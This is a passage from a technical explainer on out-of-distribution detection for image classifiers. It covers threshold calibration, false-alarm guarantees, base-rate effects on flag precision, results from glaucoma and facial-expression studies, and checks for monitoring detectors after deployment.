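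Mukhoti and colleagues suggest taking the quantile from the training set, but the resulting threshold can reject far too many new images from the training classes. Suppose each class has 1,200 training images and 512 features with an exactly Gaussian distribution. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the class mean then averages about 512 for the training images and about 896 for new images of the same class, because the covariance was fitted to the training images. A threshold that 99% of training images pass would reject nearly all the new ones. With 12,000 training images per class, the averages are 512 and 535, and a threshold set the same way would still reject about 6% of new images instead of 1%.

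Held-out data fix this problem, but the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that this rate need not hold for the set actually used. The rate for a given set follows a beta distribution. With 1,000 held-out inputs, it lies between 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With 100, the range is 1.6% to 9.9%.

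*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses a stricter threshold to keep the false-alarm rate below the target with a chosen probability. For 1,000 inputs, a target of 5% and a probability of 90%, the threshold moves from the 951st score to the 960th. The average rate falls to 4.1%, but the detector may miss a few more OOD inputs.

None of these guarantees covers the detection rate. If the score were a random number, the threshold would still produce 5% false alarms, but it would catch only 5% of the shoes. Franc and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the distributions, no method can reliably learn a near-optimal accept-or-reject rule from ID data alone. Their method also uses an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, which a deployed system may collect anyway.

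The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of familiar input separately. If a tenth of the digits are ambiguous, the detector could flag 23% of those and 3% of the clear ones and still flag 5% overall.

### How many flags are right

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector flags 95% of the OOD inputs and 5% of the ID inputs. It flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only 95 of its 590 flags (16%) are correct.

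The proportion depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are:

| OOD share of inputs | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |

The AUROC is the same in all three rows, so a user can't use it to estimate how much work the flags will create. For half of the flags to be right when 1% of inputs are OOD, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of just under 1% while still catching 95% of OOD inputs.

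Near-OOD detectors are much further from this goal. Mahalanobis++ accepted an average of 42.9% of NINCO's images at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the example, it would catch about 57 of the 100 OOD inputs, and about 10% of the inputs it flagged would be OOD.

A detector can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. In the original example, only five of the 9,410 unflagged inputs are OOD, or 0.05%, compared with 1% of all inputs. That reduction may justify 590 reviews if each takes a few seconds and a mistake has serious consequences, but probably not if each flag stops a production line.

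### When the aleatoric score detects better

The two-step rule assumes that the epistemic score is better than the aleatoric score at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In a medical experiment in *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026), this was true for unfamiliar images similar to the training images but not for very different ones. CUPID adds a small network to an already trained classifier. One branch of the network predicts a variance, which serves as the aleatoric score. The other learns to change the classifier's features as much as possible without changing the prediction, and the epistemic score measures how much the prediction changes anyway. Training keeps this change small on familiar images but doesn't control it on unfamiliar ones.

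Xu and Fan attached CUPID to a ResNet-18 that detects glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs from a collection called GLV2. Two OOD sets, PAPILA and ACRIMA, also contained eye photographs for glaucoma detection, but with different colours, contrast or cropping. The third was CIFAR-10. The AUROCs are averages over three runs:

| Score | PAPILA | ACRIMA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, epistemic | 0.877 | 0.978 | 0.898 |
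| CUPID, aleatoric | 0.379 | 0.717 | 0.983 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.733 | 0.869 | 0.887 |

The epistemic score was best on both sets of eye photographs, but the aleatoric score was best on CIFAR-10, even though aleatoric uncertainty is usually considered of little use for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Xu and Fan attribute this to the aleatoric score's stronger response to extreme mismatch. They suggest the variance branch gives high values in regions that are both underrepresented and unpredictable.

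This explanation implies that the score isn't purely aleatoric. A simpler reading is that nothing in training determines the predicted variance for unfamiliar images, so it can be higher or lower than for familiar ones. The variance was very high for CIFAR-10, but the AUROC for PAPILA was below 0.5, so the eye photographs usually received lower values than the familiar images.

In a two-step rule based on these scores, a CIFAR-10 image that passed the first check would probably fail the second. The system would withhold its prediction but give ambiguity as the reason. If an unfamiliar eye photograph passed the first check, the second would be unlikely to catch it.

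### Routing ambiguous and corrupted faces

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) tested a version of the two-step rule on facial expressions. They trained five networks on FERPlus, a set of face images with ten people's votes on each expression. They reject a face if the mutual information is high, defer it as ambiguous if only the average entropy is high, and otherwise accept the prediction.

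Inoshita and Ueno mixed clean faces with an equal number of corrupted ones as OOD inputs, and compared mutual information with a single network's maximum probability. When each score rejected 70% of the corrupted faces, mutual information kept 18.0% of the ambiguous clean faces and maximum probability kept 9.8%. They emphasize that mutual information kept about 1.8 times as many.

Both figures are poor, however, because rejecting 70% of all faces at random would keep 30% of the ambiguous ones. The AUROCs for keeping ambiguous faces while rejecting corrupted ones were 0.424 and 0.376, worse than chance. A classifier trained on seven uncertainty features reached an AUROC of only 0.476 on two kinds of corruption absent from its training data.

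The comparison also tests only the first step. Mutual information is a single score, so its lead over maximum probability doesn't show that two thresholds are better than one. The results are probably poor because the two estimates overlap. Average entropy had a rank correlation of 0.657 with disagreement among the voters, and mutual information had one of 0.586. Mutual information was barely better than average entropy at detecting the corruptions, with a mean AUROC of 0.599 against 0.587.

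Mutual information did better on 176 images that were not faces, with an AUROC of 0.754. On RAF-DB, another collection of faces, it was close to chance at 0.538. Inoshita and Ueno consider this low score desirable because the change from FERPlus was mild. But the ensemble's accuracy was only about 71% on RAF-DB, compared with 86% on FERPlus, so some users would have wanted a warning. Part of that drop may come from differences in how the two collections label expressions.

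Inoshita and Ueno found that a single network's maximum probability works better than mutual information when the only aim is to avoid wrong answers, and it takes a fifth of the computation. Their rule is useful only when ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs need different treatment.

### Checks for failure in use

Poor image quality can lower the density of familiar inputs, which is why Kumar and colleagues treat distance from the training features as aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a detector may flag more and more ordinary digits as a scanner's glass gets dirtier.

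Before deployment, the user can blur and darken held-out images in steps and record the flag rate and accuracy at each step. If flags increase long before accuracy falls, the detector is too sensitive to image quality. After deployment, the user should log the flag rate alongside simple measures of sharpness and brightness. If a detector normally flags 5% of 10,000 inputs a week, chance alone rarely moves the count outside 456 to 544, so 700 flags would indicate a real change. Either a dirty scanner or a batch of shoes could raise the count, so someone has to look at a sample of the flagged images. If they are ordinary digits that the network still reads correctly, the user can set a new threshold from recent familiar images.

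A detector may also flag too many ambiguous ID inputs, as happened with the faces. To check for this, the user can have several people label each image in a held-out sample, then compare the false-alarm rate on images where the labels agree with the rate on images where they differ. If the rates differ widely, the user can group the held-out images by softmax entropy and set a density threshold for each group. This equalizes the false-alarm rates between the groups, but a shoe with high entropy can then pass more easily as a smudge.

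Confident errors with high density are the hardest to find because both scores look normal. They can occur when feature collapse gives a shoe the features of a 7, or when people in another office write their 1s like 7s. To find them, someone has to label a random sample of the accepted inputs. If 300 labelled inputs contain no errors, the error rate among accepted inputs is below 1% with 95% confidence.

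Such a sample will usually miss rare OOD inputs. In the base-rate example, five of the 9,410 unflagged inputs are OOD, and a random sample of 300 has about a 15% chance of including any of them. The user should therefore also feed the system several kinds of inputs known to be unfamiliar and count how many it accepts.
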